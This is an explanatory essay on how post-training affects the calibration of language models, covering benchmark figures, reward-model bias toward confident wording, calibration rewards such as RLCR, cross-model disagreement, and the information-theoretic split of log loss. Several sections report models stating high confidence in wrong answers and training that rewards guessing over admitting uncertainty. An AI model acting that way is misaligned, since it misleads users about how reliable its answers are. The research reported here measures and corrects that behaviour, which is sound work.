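If a bent coin lands heads 80% of the time, a forecaster who gives heads a 99% chance expects 0.08 bits of surprise per toss but gets 1.34 on average, which is overconfidence. A forecaster who gives heads 65% expects 0.93 bits and gets 0.80, which is underconfidence. Expected and actual surprise match for a forecast of 80%, but they also match for a forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of the coin, so entropy calibration does not measure how well informed a model is.

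Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on continuing Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. The models had too much entropy, and the excess grew with every step of the output, while their log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. This probably happens because a model occasionally samples a rare token, which creates an unfamiliar context and makes its next predictions less certain. Larger models did little better on prose. At the scaling rate typical of the text datasets, cutting the error to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much training data.

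Yang and colleagues found the opposite, that the Branching Factor falls as the output grows. The difference may be due to their sampling with top-p at 0.9, which discards the rare tokens that start this kind of drift.

Instruction tuning reversed the error in Cao and colleagues' tests. It lowered entropy and raised log loss. The largest tuned Qwen2.5 models ended up with too little entropy, although the link to model size did not hold in every family. Lowering the temperature has a similar drawback. The higher log loss means the tuned models assign less probability to what people actually wrote, which is the loss of coverage expected from mode collapse. Christiano's objection implies that this loss is not necessarily a fault in an assistant.

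Cao and colleagues also prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how much uncertainty that token would lead to later. It corrects the entropy without raising the log loss, provided the predictions of that uncertainty are good enough. But it would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so nobody could run it in practice.

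### How well calibrated are current models?

The belief that post-training harms calibration comes in large part from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites the report as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, possibly by sharpening their output probabilities. That explanation concerns token probabilities, but according to Damani and colleagues, Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of RLHF models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The harm to calibration therefore depended on how confidence was measured.

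Figures for recent models are mixed but show clear progress. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), published in July, gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
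| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 |

The newest large models have about half the calibration error of their predecessors from roughly a year earlier, which is evidence against the idea that more post-training always means more overconfidence. Small models such as Flash-Lite can still be poorly calibrated. The measures can also disagree. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the ECE got worse while the Brier score improved. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

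Calibration is much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Scale AI, which publishes the leaderboard, uses each model's stated confidence and reports a root-mean-square (RMS) error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. (The ten answers in the small table would score 0.26 instead of 0.23.) The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the scores as of 18 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46% and 50%, GPT-5 Pro had 32% and 49%, and Llama 4 Maverick, an older model from Meta, had 6% and 83%.

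Claude Opus 4.6 has a calibration error of 7% on one test and 46% on another. The tests use different formulas, but that cannot explain a difference this large. The model's accuracy was 76% on the first test and 34% on the second, and its confidence evidently fell much less. A model can be well calibrated on a mixture of questions and badly overconfident on the hard ones, so calibration error depends on the test as well as the model.

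Some of the apparent overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam may come from errors in the answer key. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a confident correct answer is marked as a mistake, which makes the model look more overconfident than it is.

A model with low accuracy can still be well calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and found an expected calibration error of 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, which got only 41% right. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both scored 0.12, while several older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, were above 0.4. At the highest confidence level, where users are most likely to accept an answer unchecked, the gap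 between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini.

Even a recent model can state nearly the same high confidence for every answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) reports that in a question-answering test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with an average of 98.5%. Of these answers, 82.9% were correct, so 21 were wrong, when the stated confidence implied about two. In the study's "buried" condition, the model stated a confidence below 90 for only five answers, four of which were wrong. A lower score was therefore a useful sign of error, but few of the model's wrong answers had one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence over more of the scale.

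System cards, which developers publish with new models, often approach the same problem by counting false claims. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports that the model is more accurate than Opus 4.8 overall but hallucinates factual claims slightly more. Both can happen if the newer model declines fewer questions. Suppose an older model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while a newer one answers 90 and gets 68 right. The newer model is more accurate but makes 22 false claims instead of 20.

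### Rewards for sounding sure

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models rate answers higher when they state high confidence. They took answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, and had a reward model rate each answer twice, once with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) attached and once with a random low one (0 to 3). ArmoRM, a widely available reward model, rated the high-confidence version higher for 2,884 of the better answers and the low-confidence version higher for 89. For the worse answers, the counts were 2,598 and 374.

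The two texts were otherwise identical, so answer quality cannot explain the preference. The preference was also strong enough to override quality. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM rated the better answer higher in 92% of pairs, but this fell to 41% when the better answer carried a low confidence score and the worse one a high score. A model trained with DPO, which can also act as a reward model, had a weaker bias and rated the high-confidence version higher for about 60% of the good answers.

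The evidence is mixed on whether this bias makes the trained models overconfident. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and found that stated confidence moved into the highest bands. Their main experiment covered two models, two ways of prompting and six datasets, and ECE fell after standard RLHF, meaning calibration improved, in 13 of the 24 combinations. These results do not support their general statement that standard RLHF worsened calibration.

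Improved accuracy explains at least some of these cases. When Llama 3 wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, RLHF raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or 98.5% before and 99.6% after. The gap would then have shrunk because accuracy rose much more than confidence. A falling ECE therefore doesn't prove that a model has become better at judging its own answers.

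The remedies that Leng and colleagues propose show the same ambiguity. One, PPO-C, removes the confidence score from an answer before the reward model grades it, then raises the reward for confidence if the grade is above the recent average and lowers it if the grade is below. On CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, this cut Llama 3's ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 compared with ordinary RLHF, but accuracy stayed at about 77% and AUROC at 0.58. The model's confidence scores fell to a more realistic level overall, but they were no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

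Reward models learn from human choices, so some of the bias probably begins with people. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the preference data used to train an open reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 5.0% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.9% against 2.7%. The raters preferred plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty.

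The reward model exaggerated this. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", without the city. On average, plain openings scored 4.03, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86. These scores are consistent with the results for ArmoRM, because Leng and colleagues compared high confidence only with low confidence, not with plain answers.

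However, people can take a plain statement as a sign of certainty. In a trivia game, 25 participants had to decide whether to rely on an assistant or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty. Training that only removes hedges therefore makes a model sound certain to its users.

The effect on users can last. In another version of the game, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, then used hedges correctly in the next 30. Participants made the right decision in 86% of these later rounds, compared with 98% for a group whose assistant had started out too hesitant. The study used language models from 2023, so its figures for how often models hedge are out of date, but its findings about readers should stay relevant for longer.

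Raters may have had some reason to dislike hedges. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models were right 32% of the time when they hedged and 53% when they expressed certainty, so a rater who marks down hedged answers will often mark down wrong ones. But a reward model can then learn to penalise hedged wording itself, as the answers without a city show.

### When a confident mistake costs nothing

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards creates a different problem by favouring guesses over admissions of uncertainty. If a correct answer earns 1 and a model has a 5% chance of guessing it, guessing earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Many benchmarks score answers the same way. The training reward also ignores any confidence the model states. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article about Damani and colleagues' work, compares the resulting models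 to a loud person who is equally certain about everything.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with rewards based only on whether its answers were right or wrong. The trained model had an accuracy of 63%, an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that gave 100% confidence for every answer would get the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC. This also holds for the trained model's averages on six question sets from outside its training, where accuracy was 54%, ECE and Brier score were both 0.46, and AUROC was again 0.50.

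Whether such training "hurts calibration", as the paper's abstract puts it, depends on the test. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.53 in the base model to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. On the six unfamiliar datasets, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model became more confident on these new questions without becoming much more accurate, which is a clear case of artificial certainty.

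### Making honest confidence pay

Damani and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with every answer and subtracts the squared error from the reward:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

As before, $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is correct. The squared error is then $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so the average reward is

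$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The stated confidence $q$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.40.

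The first term in the reward is essential. With the Brier term alone, an answer with an honest confidence of 70% would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, the highest possible score. Log loss, the other common penalty, can favor deliberate mistakes even with the first term in place. In natural logarithms, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A real attempt would score better than a deliberate mistake only if its chance of being right were above about 65%. Squared error avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

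In the main experiment, the researchers trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares the results with those from ordinary right-or-wrong training.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
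| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | Right-or-wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved AUROC as well as ECE, unlike PPO-C on CommonsenseQA, so the model learned something about which of its answers were wrong. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model scored 0.09 even without that analysis. Most of the gain therefore comes from the reward rather than the extra reasoning.

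MIT EECS writes that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%, which is true on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions, it cut the error by a little over half, to an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21, which is still large. A separate model trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were correct had a similar ECE of 0.24, though it was much worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. When the RLCR model attempted an unfamiliar question several times, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

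RLCR needs an answer key, and Mason and Anand argue that this is a fundamental limit. For example, a model might be asked what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. A supervisor who sees only the model's text and lacks the resources to check it will give a plausible summary the same reward whether or not the study exists. That reward therefore cannot train the model to give the summary when the study exists and decline when it doesn't.

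The argument is valid but narrower than it seems. It covers only answers that nobody checks, and the results on unfamiliar questions suggest that caution learned on checked answers partly carries over to unchecked ones. It also sets a stricter standard than calibration. If half of all such studies exist, a model that answers with 50% confidence is calibrated, even though it can't tell which ones exist.

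### When every sample agrees

Agreement among samples is an attractive measure of confidence because it needs no answer key or special training. It works only if a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones, and mode collapse removes that difference.

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 80% of the time and gives each of two wrong answers 10% of the time. On a hard question, it gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30%, and another wrong answer 20%. The probability that two samples agree is 0.66 on the easy question and 0.38 on the hard one, so ten samples of each will usually show which answer to distrust. If post-training then raises all these probabilities to the tenth power and rescales them, an extreme case of the sharpening that typicality bias can cause, the probability of agreement rises to practically 1 on the easy question and 0.99 on the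 hard one. Ten samples of the hard question will now all give the same wrong answer about 94% of the time.

The exact probabilities still rank the two questions in the same order, but a user would need hundreds of samples to see it. Semantic entropy doesn't help, because the sampled answers all have the same meaning. This is common in practice, and it happened on many TruthfulQA questions.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compare a model's answers with those of other models. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity between the model's own samples and $\bar{s}_{\text{other}}$ the average similarity between its samples and the other models'. They define

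$$\text{AU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{own}}, \qquad \text{TU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{other}}, \qquad \text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is disagreement among a model's own answers. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is the extra disagreement that appears when other models answer, and total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of the two. If one model always answers 1932 and four others answer 1928, 1930, 1933 and 1935, then AU is 0 and EU is as high as it can be. The high EU is a sign that the first model may be overconfident, which AU alone would not show.

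They tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers on ten tasks. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than AU on every task, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, the wrong ones had a clearly higher EU than the right ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AU had an AUROC of only 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.59 for GPT-4o, so agreement among either model's own answers poorly predicted whether they were correct. Adding the other models raised these to 0.58 and 0.70.

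The practical benefit was smaller than one might expect from the AUROC gains. When the HotpotQA system declined the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty, its accuracy on the rest was 69.2% using TU and 66.2% using AU. On trivia questions, declining by EU alone gave an accuracy of 61.8%, against 69.0% for AU, so EU works better as an addition to sample agreement than as a replacement for it.

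Disagreement between models is also ambiguous when a question has several good answers. Two correct summaries of the same article can differ a great deal, which raises EU. Hamidieh and colleagues found that EU worked best where models phrase the right answer similarly but make different mistakes.

Comparing answers from different models fails when the models make the same mistake, because their agreement looks like confirmation. Shared mistakes are more likely when developers train the models on outputs from the same teacher models, since they may all repeat the teachers' errors.

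## How can information theory separate real refinement from false certainty?

Entropy can fall because a model has learned more about the right answers, or only because it now assigns higher probabilities to its answers. Log loss on questions with known answers distinguishes these cases because it splits exactly into two parts. One measures how much information the model's probabilities give about the right answers, and the other measures how miscalibrated those probabilities are.

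### The three parts of log loss

For each question in a set, a model gives a forecast $S$, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. Let $Y$ be the right answer. Questions with the same forecast form a group. If the model gives yes a probability of 70% on 100 questions and the answer is yes on 60 of them, that group's forecast is $s$ = 70% and its true frequency is $c$ = 60%.

Each group is like the bent coin, with $c$ as the truth and $s$ as the forecast. Its average log loss is therefore the entropy of the truth plus a KL divergence, $H(c) + D(c \,\|\, s)$. Averaging over all groups, with $C$ for the true frequencies that belong to the forecast $S$, gives

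$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 S_Y] = \mathbb{E}[H(C)] + \mathbb{E}[D(C \,\|\, S)]$$

The first term on the right is $H(Y \mid S)$, the entropy left in the answers for someone who has seen the forecasts. The mutual information $I(S;Y)$ is the amount by which seeing the forecasts reduces the entropy of the answers, so $H(Y \mid S) = H(Y) - I(S;Y)$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 S_Y] = \underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{I(S;Y)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D(C \,\|\, S)]}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

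Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so no model can change it. Resolution is the number of bits that the forecasts carry about the right answers, and "refinement" here means an increase in resolution. Miscalibration is the loss added by stating probabilities that differ from the actual frequencies.

The idea comes from weather forecasting. Allan Murphy published the three-part split for the Brier score in 1973, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) proves a similar split for yes/no forecasts under any strictly proper score. A score is strictly proper if forecasters do best only by stating their real probabilities, as with log loss and the Brier score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split to any finite number of outcomes.

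### Equal confidence, unequal information

Suppose half the questions on a long yes/no list have the answer yes, so the uncertainty about each answer is 1 bit. A model favours yes and no equally often, always gives its favoured answer a probability of 70%, and is right 70% of the time whichever answer it favours. The table compares this model with three possible successors that give their favoured answer 90%, and with a model that always gives each answer 50%.

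| Model | Forecast entropy | Resolution | Miscalibration | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 70%, right 70% | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.881 |
| Gives 90%, right 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Gives 90%, right 80% | 0.469 | 0.278 | 0.064 | 0.786 |
| Gives 90%, right 70% | 0.469 | 0.119 | 0.222 | 1.103 |
| Always gives 50% | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

All three successors have 0.412 bits less forecast entropy than the original. The one that is right 90% of the time also gained 0.412 bits of information, so its extra confidence is fully justified. The one that is still right 70% of the time gained no information, and miscalibration adds 0.222 bits to its log loss. Its log loss is therefore higher than that of the model that always gives 50%, whose forecasts carry no information.

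The successor that is right 80% of the time gained 0.159 bits of information, which leaves 0.253 bits of the fall in entropy without support. This adds only 0.064 bits to its log loss, because the KL divergence is small for small errors and grows quickly for large ones, so its log loss is still lower than the original's. Any model that gives 90% beats the original if it is right more than about 77% of the time, so log loss can improve even when some of the certainty is artificial.

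DeGroot and Fienberg define refinement without using a score. For two calibrated forecasters, A is at least as refined as B if someone could produce B's forecasts by adding random noise to A's. In the example, one could take the answers of the model that is right 90% of the time, reverse a quarter of them at random, and label them all 70%. The result would be right 70% of the time (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%), just like the original model. The reverse is impossible because adding noise can't raise accuracy from 70% to 90%. The falsely certain successor gives the same answers as the original model but labels them 90% instead of 70%, and anyone who knows this can change the labels back.

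This ordering is only partial. Compare a calibrated model that is right 75% of the time on every question with one that is certain and correct on 22% of questions and gives 50% on the rest. Neither model's forecasts can be reproduced from the other's. The first has the better Brier score (0.188 against 0.195), and the second has the better log loss (0.78 against 0.81). When a change improves forecasts on some questions and worsens them on others, as here, the choice of score determines whether it counts as refinement overall.

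The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg note that such forecasts are useless to anyone who already knows the base rate. Foster and Hart (2022) add that forecasters can always make their calibration score arbitrarily small, and recommend testing for expertise with the Brier score instead.

### The recalibration test

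Real forecasts take many values, so there are seldom enough identical ones to group. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove a formula that makes grouping unnecessary. Let $g$ be any rule that replaces one forecast with another, such as "change 90% to 70%". Then

$$H(Y \mid S) = \min_g \, \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 g(S)_Y]$$

The log loss that remains after the best possible recalibration is the uncertainty that the forecasts leave, and whatever the recalibration removed was miscalibration. This suggests a procedure for comparing a model before and after post-training:

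1. Collect questions with known answers that neither model has seen in training, and record each model's probability for every possible answer.
2. Split the questions at random, and use one half to fit a recalibration for each model. Temperature scaling is the simplest kind. It applies a temperature $T$ to the probabilities of the complete answers and picks the $T$ with the lowest log loss.
3. On the other half, compute each model's log loss before recalibration ($L_{\text{before}}$) and after it ($L_{\text{after}}$), and the log loss of a constant forecast of the base rates ($L_{\text{base}}$).
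4. Estimate the miscalibration as $L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$ and the resolution as $L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{after}}$.

For the falsely certain successor, the best $T$ is about 2.6, which lowers its confidence from 90% to 70% and its log loss from 1.103 to 0.881. The original model has the same loss, so post-training added no information about these questions. For the successor that is right 90% of the time, the best $T$ is 1 and the loss stays at 0.469.

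Recalibrating matters because raw log loss can get worse while a model learns. A model that gives 99% confidence and is right 85% of the time has a log loss of 1.01, higher than the original's 0.88, but its forecasts carry 0.39 bits about the answers, more than three times as many as the original's. Berta and colleagues saw something similar in training an image classifier, whose raw loss reached its lowest point before its loss after temperature scaling did. Stopping training at the lowest raw loss would have given up some refinement. They recommend choosing the training checkpoint by the loss after recalibration and correcting the confidence at the end.

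Miscalibration can hide much of the information in current language models' forecasts. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene, along with results from up to 16 related experiments. They asked the models for the probability that a direct test would support each hypothesis. Half the hypotheses were supported, and a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did not score significantly better than that, but they ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75.

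The Brier score splits in the same way as log loss, so a score near 0.25 means here that miscalibration raised these models' scores about as much as their information lowered them. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because the stated probabilities of support were too low on average, which means they leaned towards "not supported" rather than hedging towards 50%. Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the log-odds ($\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$), corrected most of this and left the ranking unchanged. *ConfidenceBench* also found several models with reasonable accuracy that scored worse than its baseline of calibrated random answers.

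Igoe and colleagues also tested the individual updates. After each new experimental result, they compared the change in the model's log-odds with the actual change in the odds of support. The models' updates were larger than the outcomes justified. A model's estimates can therefore be too low on average and still shift too much with each piece of evidence.

The test needs the same target for both models. Researchers who work with free-text answers often predict whether the model's own answer is correct, and that target changes with the model. Uncertainty is then 0.881 bits for the model that is right 70% of the time and 0.469 bits for the one that is right 90% of the time. Both state a constant confidence, so both have a resolution of zero, and the real improvement appears as a fall in uncertainty. Damani and colleagues studied a similar case, in which right-or-wrong training raised accuracy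 on HotpotQA but left the model's stated confidence useless for spotting mistakes.

### How the estimates can mislead

The formula for recalibration takes the minimum over every possible rule, and no finite set of questions is large enough to estimate that minimum. A very flexible rule will fit accidents in the data. Isotonic regression, a common choice, finds the best rule that never reverses the order of the forecasts. Suppose one fits it to two yes/no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, using forecasts that are pure noise, and then measures the loss on the same two questions. The score is perfect unless the question with the higher forecast has the answer no and the other yes, which happens a quarter of the time. The average loss would appear to be 0.25 bits, when the true value is 1. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) gives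 the same warning about isotonic fits to evaluation data, and treats the resulting split as a description rather than a replacement for a score on fresh data.

Binning has a similar effect. With ten bins and 200 questions, forecasts that carry no information will appear to carry about 0.03 bits, roughly a quarter of the original model's real 0.119 bits.

Rigid rules err in the other direction. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, so it resists overfitting, but it never moves a probability across 50%. If hypotheses with a stated probability of 40% are true 60% of the time, temperature scaling cannot correct this, and the test wrongly counts some of the miscalibration as missing information. Platt scaling can correct it because it also allows a shift. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling is sufficient in the idealised case of two balanced classes and bell-shaped scores,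 and recommend adding a shift when the data are lopsided.

Rules that preserve order also fail when confidence runs backwards. A model that gives 90% to its favoured answer and is right only 10% of the time has a terrible log loss of 3.0 bits. It nevertheless carries 0.531 bits of information, because one could simply reverse its answers. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression cannot do that. The models in Mason and Anand's tests, which tended to be more confident when they were wrong, would look less informative than they were under either method. (Whether a user could exploit such information is another matter, since the reversal might not hold on the next set of questions.)

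Random error can be larger than the effect. For the original model, the log loss on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.56 bits, so an average over 200 questions has a standard error of 0.04 bits. Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces this error, because much of the variation cancels in the difference. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* that several answers to one prompt do not count as independent questions. They decide whether to adopt a recalibration separately from fitting it, and keep the old confidence scores unless a comparison on fresh questions supports the new ones.

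Log loss also has the practical weakness of being infinite if a model gives the right answer a probability of zero. This happens easily when researchers estimate the probabilities by sampling. If the right answer doesn't occur in ten samples, its estimated probability is zero, even if its true probability is 5%. Researchers can add a small amount to every count, but the loss then depends on the amount they choose. The Brier score stays finite and can be split in the same way.

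### Information that a calibration curve cannot show

A calibration curve plots how often answers are correct at each level of confidence. It cannot reveal that two kinds of question with the same confidence have very different chances of success. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, add a term for this. With $X$ for everything the model has received about the question, they write log loss as

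$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 S_Y] = \mathbb{E}[D(C \,\|\, S)] + I(Y;X \mid S) + H(Y \mid X)$$

The middle term is the information about the answer that the input contains and the forecast leaves out. In their example, two kinds of case are equally common. The answer is yes in 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, and the model always forecasts a 50% chance of yes. Its calibration curve is perfect, but its forecasts leave out 0.531 bits of that information per question, as much as the best successor in the earlier table conveys.

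Dey and colleagues give a more realistic case. A model states 80% confidence in every answer, and 80% of its answers are right. The other 20% are all wrong because the model confuses minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every mistake. If the model had stated 90%, correcting it to 80% would lower the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16, and the remaining 0.16 would be hidden information that no recalibration can recover.

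Detecting information that a confidence score leaves out requires more than the score itself. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest comparing the forecasts with those of a stronger reference model, while Dey and colleagues test whether the remaining errors correlate with features of the question. A pattern in the errors proves that the score left something out, but finding no pattern is much weaker evidence that it didn't, since the test may have looked at the wrong features.

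A model's stated confidence often omits information about its internal state. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as a lossy channel, because a model that states 95% in many different internal states doesn't convey the differences between them. In a test with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, the researchers combined answers on eight classification tasks by weighting each vote by its stated confidence. Accuracy was 73.1% with an unweighted majority vote, 75.3% with coarse confidence levels and 78.3% with finer numerical scores. Finer scores can therefore preserve more information, but they do not guarantee calibration.

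In the extreme case, a model states 100% confidence in every answer, so its confidence carries no information. Its AUROC is 0.5, but *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts ties as failures, so the model scores 0.

A recalibration test on stated confidence can therefore miss knowledge that the model has. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, for example, only the token probabilities helped tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have to run the recalibration test on both stated confidence and token probabilities to tell whether post-training removed information or only stopped the model from expressing it.

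### Can processing add information?

The data-processing inequality sets a limit on what a model can gain by working on what it already has. If a result $Z$ depends on the truth $Y$ only through some input $X$, then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

The proof starts from two equal expressions for the information that $X$ and $Z$ together carry about $Y$, $I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z \mid X)$ and $I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X \mid Z)$. Once $X$ is known, $Z$ adds nothing about $Y$, so $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is zero. Therefore $I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;X \mid Z)$, which cannot exceed $I(Y;X)$. Bröcker proves the matching result that a forecast computed from another forecast never has higher resolution than the original.

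Lowering the temperature is processing of this kind. It can turn a probability of 70% into 90%, but both versions carry the same 0.119 bits. Rewriting an answer in a firmer tone adds no information either. A majority vote over many samples can be right more often than one sample because each sample is a noisy reading of the model's distribution. The vote reduces that noise, recovering information that the distribution already contained.

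Post-training as a whole is not bound by this limit because it brings in new data. Human-written answers, ratings and the results of automatic checks all depend on the truth in ways that the base model's outputs do not. Igoe and colleagues trained an open Qwen3 model on 32,000 labelled examples from each of three areas of biology, using rewards or losses based on proper scores. Their best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.82, better than either frontier model. The comparison favours their model, since only it had trained on the task. The same company, Edison Scientific, led both the benchmark and the training. When they trained on two areas and tested on the third, the calibration carried over but the ability to rank hypotheses did not, because that required data from the third area.

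The limit applies fully when a model's own judgement is the only training signal. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, warn that if one model family supplies the proposals, the targets and the evaluations, rising scores may reflect the family's growing agreement with itself rather than greater competence. Training a model to repeat its own most common answer would lower its entropy without adding evidence about whether that answer is true.

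A serious objection to using the inequality in this way is that a model can make its answers far more useful without consulting any outside source. The text of the question "Is 391 prime?" already contains all the information needed to answer it, but someone who can't factor numbers can't get the answer from it. On a list of such questions, half of them about primes, a model that guesses has a log loss of 1 bit. If it works through the possible divisors in writing, finding for example that 391 is 17 × 23, and reaches 99% confidence with 99% accuracy on the list, its loss falls to 0.08 bits.

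V-information makes this idea precise. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. The usable information in $X$ is the amount by which the best of these methods reduces log loss compared with the best constant forecast $q$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \min_{q} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q_Y] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f(X)_Y]$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only simple methods, processing can increase the usable information. For example, writing out a number's factorisation gives more usable information to a reader who can multiply but not factor. Zenil and colleagues likewise distinguish between the information that exists and the information a procedure can reach within its budget. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it sets only an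 upper limit, and a model may be far below that limit.

The objection is right about what reasoning can do, and the recalibration test already allows for it. The test measures the information in the forecast, not in the question. If a model reasons its way to better answers, its log loss after recalibration falls, and that is real refinement even though no new evidence arrived. If reasoning only raises confidence, as it did for the token probability of "1932", the recalibrated loss stays where it was. (The test itself measures usable information, for an observer whose only available methods are the recalibration rules.)

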